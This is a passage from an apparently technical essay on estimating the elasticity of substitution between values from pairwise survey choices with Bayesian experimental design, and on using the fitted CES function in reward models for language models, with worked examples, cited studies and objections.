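1. Each program adds 1, 2, 4, 6 or 9 years of health per child and, independently, 1, 2, 4, 6 or 9 years of schooling. This makes 25 possible programs and 100 pairs in which one program is better for health and the other for schooling.
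2. Every program combines both values. Some are balanced, and others are lopsided in one direction or the other.
3. Researchers check the scales before fitting anything. For values without natural units, several people score each option independently, and a cancellation test shows whether any additive scale could fit the choices.
4. About one question in ten comes back some weeks later with the options in reverse order, to measure how often people change their answers.
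5. Respondents can say that the programs are equally good, that they can't compare them, or that nobody should make such a trade. The dataset stores these as three different answers.
6. Researchers set aside a fifth of the choices, including some of the most lopsided programs. They then test which of several functions, fitted to the remaining choices, predicts them best.

Each record would hold the amounts in both options, the exact wording, the answer, the situation and an anonymous code for the respondent. To train a reward model, the researchers would also need to describe each program in several styles. Otherwise, if education programs were described more formally than others, the model could learn to reward formal prose rather than education.

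The survey would use five levels per value because three would reveal little about whether σ is constant. The held-out lopsided programs are especially useful because a strong optimizer is likely to push a system toward such cases.

### Estimating σ from pairs

The CES function gives each program a utility U, with a as the weight on health. The logit model then gives the chance that a person prefers program A to program B:

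P = 1/(1 + e^(−k·(U_A − U_B)))

The parameter k measures how sharply the person distinguishes between utilities. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all questions, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's answer. The researcher estimates a, ρ and k by maximizing this sum, then calculates σ from ρ. If people answer at random with probability r, the researcher replaces P with r/2 + (1−r)·P.

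Suppose k is 1, a is 0.5, and the choice is between a balanced program with 4 years each of health and schooling and a lopsided one with 9 years of health and 1 of schooling. The balanced program has a utility of 4 whatever σ is. The last column shows the probability a researcher should give each value of σ after one person chooses the balanced program, if the researcher started with 25 percent on each.

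| σ | Utility of the lopsided program | Chance of choosing the balanced program | Probability of this σ after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5 | 27% | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 21% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 90% | 38% |

If the person gave independent answers to ten such questions and chose the balanced program seven times, the data would be about 55 times as likely under a σ of 1 as under perfect substitutes.

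That comparison assumes equal weights. A person who treats the values as perfect substitutes but gives health a weight of 0.25 would also choose the balanced program 73 percent of the time. To tell the two people apart, the researcher swaps the amounts in the unbalanced program, so that it offers 1 year of health and 9 of schooling. The person with a σ of 1 still chooses the balanced program 73 percent of the time, while the other person's rate falls to 5 percent.

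If the true σ is 1 and other questions have already determined k, 50 answers split between the pair and its mirror image give a 95 percent interval for σ of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. With 200 answers, the interval narrows to about 0.85 to 1.2. Few people will answer 200 questions about two values, so the choice of questions matters.

### Choosing the next question

Bayesian experimental design is a method for choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. The researcher starts with a probability for every combination of parameters, as in the table above, and then repeats four steps:

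1. For each possible question, predict how likely each answer is.
2. Work out how the probabilities of the parameters would change after each answer.
3. Ask the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most.
4. Update the probabilities with the actual answer.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy after getting the answer.

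Identifying the right value of σ with certainty from the four in the table would take 2 bits of information. Comparing the balanced program with one that has 9 and 1 years provides 0.18 bits on average. Replacing the lopsided program with one that has 6 and 2 years lowers the gain to 0.02 bits. Comparing 4 and 4 with 2 and 2 provides nothing, because all four values of σ predict that 88 percent of answers will favor the larger program. A question with a fairly predictable answer can still be useful if the possible values of σ give that answer different probabilities.

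Statisticians have made the CES function a standard test case for these methods. In *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, Kerrigan, Naesseth and Rainforth (2025) simulated people who compare two baskets of three goods and rate their preference from 0 to 1. They then estimated ρ, the weights and the strength of the response from the answers to ten questions. The table shows the typical errors, averaged over 50 simulated people.

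| How the computer chose questions | Error in ρ | Error in σ |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.251 | 317 |
| Highest expected information gain | 0.047 | 24.9 |
| New criterion | 0.018 | 1.77 |
| New criterion, aimed at σ | 0.022 | 0.53 |

The errors in σ look enormous because σ is very sensitive to ρ when ρ is close to 1. An increase in ρ from 0.50 to 0.52 raises σ only from 2 to 2.08, but an increase from 0.97 to 0.99 raises it from 33 to 100. Information gain is the same for ρ and σ, because each determines the other. The new criterion depends on how far apart the possible values are, so researchers can use it to target σ. Its advantage on σ is uncertain because the standard errors are large (15.7 for the 24.9 and 1.0 for the 1.77).

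The simulated people are also much easier to study than real ones. Their ρ always lies between 0 and 1, so σ is never below 1, but most of the Americans in the 50-budget dictator games had an estimated ρ below zero. The simulated people also answer far too precisely. When the baskets are 50 units apart and one is better by one point of utility (on a scale of about 100), they favor the wrong basket less than once in 10,000 questions. Real people contradict themselves about a quarter of the time when they see the same pair again.

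*Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network in advance to choose the questions, then retrains it partway through using the answers so far. On a ten-question CES task with simulated respondents, this gained about 13.9 nats of information, compared with 2.5 for random questions and 9.3 for a fixed set chosen in advance. Each nat divides the range of plausible parameters by about 2.7, so the advantage over random questions is very large. But choosing the best next question each time, without planning ahead, gained 13.3 nats, which is within the margin of error of Step-DAD's result.

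Real respondents may also struggle if the amounts change greatly from one question to the next. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore limited how much the baskets could change over a simulated survey. Under the tighter limit, planning one question ahead gained 7.0, compared with 5.3 without planning. Planning three questions ahead gained only 6.4, possibly because approximation errors accumulated.

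No method is best for every task. In *TESTBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) compared methods on eight tasks, in what they believe is the largest controlled comparison so far. Well-chosen fixed questions did surprisingly well on several tasks, and the methods that gained the most information did not always estimate the parameters best.

These simulations show that a computer can recover σ quickly when people have CES preferences, but they don't show whether people have them. If the CES model is wrong, an adaptive survey will keep asking questions that would be informative only if the model were right. A sensible first study with people would give everyone the same core questions, choose some of the rest adaptively and draw others at random. The random questions would provide a fair test of the CES function.

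### Putting σ into a reward

A developer could train a separate reward model for each value and combine their scores with the fitted CES function. *Projection Optimization* (2025) studies rewards of this form, using a weighted power function whose exponent p corresponds to ρ. When p is 1, the function is the usual weighted sum, and a developer can train a separate language model for each value and combine the models afterward without further training. This doesn't work for other exponents, so *Projection Optimization* develops another algorithm.

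In the earlier example, a critical answer about a poem scored 9 for honesty and 3 for kindness, an encouraging answer scored 4 and 8, and a compromise scored 6 on both. An equally weighted linear reward gives all three a 6. A CES reward with a σ of 1 gives them 5.2, 5.7 and 6, respectively. It also changes the direction of training, because one more point of kindness in the critical answer is worth as much as three more points of honesty.

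Several developers have already adopted curved rewards without measuring anyone's σ. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues that adding scores together can hide a critically low score behind many good ones and keeps rewarding gains on values that are already satisfactory. It proposes a curved reward based on economists' assumptions about diminishing returns, with a threshold for the lowest desirable score.

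The strongest numerical evidence comes from chemistry, where *C-MORAL* (2026) trains a language model to improve several properties of a molecule at once. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the rewards with the geometric mean, which changes σ from infinity to 1, raised the success rate from 24.2 to 39.7 percent. Also putting the properties on a common scale from 0 to 1 raised it to 48.9 percent. A molecule that fails on one property may be useless, so σ is probably low in this task. Values such as honesty and kindness may behave differently.

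To replace these assumptions with estimates, developers need to learn the exponent from judgments. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask whether a computer can infer a policymaker's priorities from past decisions. They study power means, which have the same form as the CES function but combine the utilities of different people instead of amounts of different values. They prove that these functions can be learned from pairwise comparisons, even noisy ones, and that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially. They assume that the computer is given everyone's utility under each decision, much as the charity dataset records the amount of each value.

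Errors in the scores matter more when σ is low. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) shows that estimating a weighted product of average utilities, the case where σ is 1, can require arbitrarily many samples. Suppose one value has a weight of 0.05 and every other value is at its maximum of 1. If the first value averages zero, overall utility is zero, but if it averages one in a million, overall utility is about 0.5. A developer might need millions of observations to distinguish the two cases. Setting a minimum score above zero solves the statistical problem, but the developer then has to justify that minimum.

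A developer could also leave the reward model's design as it is and add the new comparisons to its training data. A neural network can learn curvature by itself if it is trained on enough mixtures. Researchers would then use the fitted σ to test the reward model, calculating its rate of exchange at several ratios and comparing it with people's.

### Objections to using the estimates

People weigh honesty against kindness differently when a doctor gives a diagnosis than when a guest comments on dinner. The two situations therefore need separate weights, but they could still share one elasticity of substitution, σ. Researchers could estimate a weight for each situation, test whether a single σ predicts choices in situations the model hasn't seen, and report several elasticities if it doesn't.

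The number of values is a harder problem. Ten values form 45 pairs and 301 values form 45,150, and each pair could have its own σ. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay, argues that learning values is feasible only if a few underlying dimensions drive people's choices. By its rough calculation, learning from demonstrations takes about 200 times as many examples with 1,000 dimensions as with ten. It suggests a test that the proposed dataset could include. If there are about ten dimensions, predictions of people's answers should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. The essay also cites evidence that a few internal directions in language models track whether something is good. One reader objected that such a direction depends on everything the model has already learned about goodness, so it doesn't show that goodness is simple.

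Another objection is that an average σ may describe nobody, as with the ten residents choosing between nursing and tutoring. Keeping each person's answers separate prevents this statistical error, but a system that serves everyone still has to weigh their interests against each other. If it combines people's utilities with a CES function, that function needs its own σ, which determines how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Individuals' choices between health and schooling don't reveal this second σ. Researchers could ask people about it directly, but using the answers in a reward would be a political decision.

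The most serious objection is that people's choices may be a poor guide to how a system should act. If σ were estimated from answers that barely change with the number of birds saved, a system using it would learn to neglect large numbers of birds. Another objection, from Rawls, is that a function can describe how someone balances two principles without justifying that balance.

Researchers can reduce this problem but not remove it. They could show respondents what their fitted σ implies in a few extreme cases, such as a program with nine years of health and no schooling, and let them revise their answers. The dataset should keep both the original and revised answers so that developers can see where reflection changed a trade-off and decide which to use.
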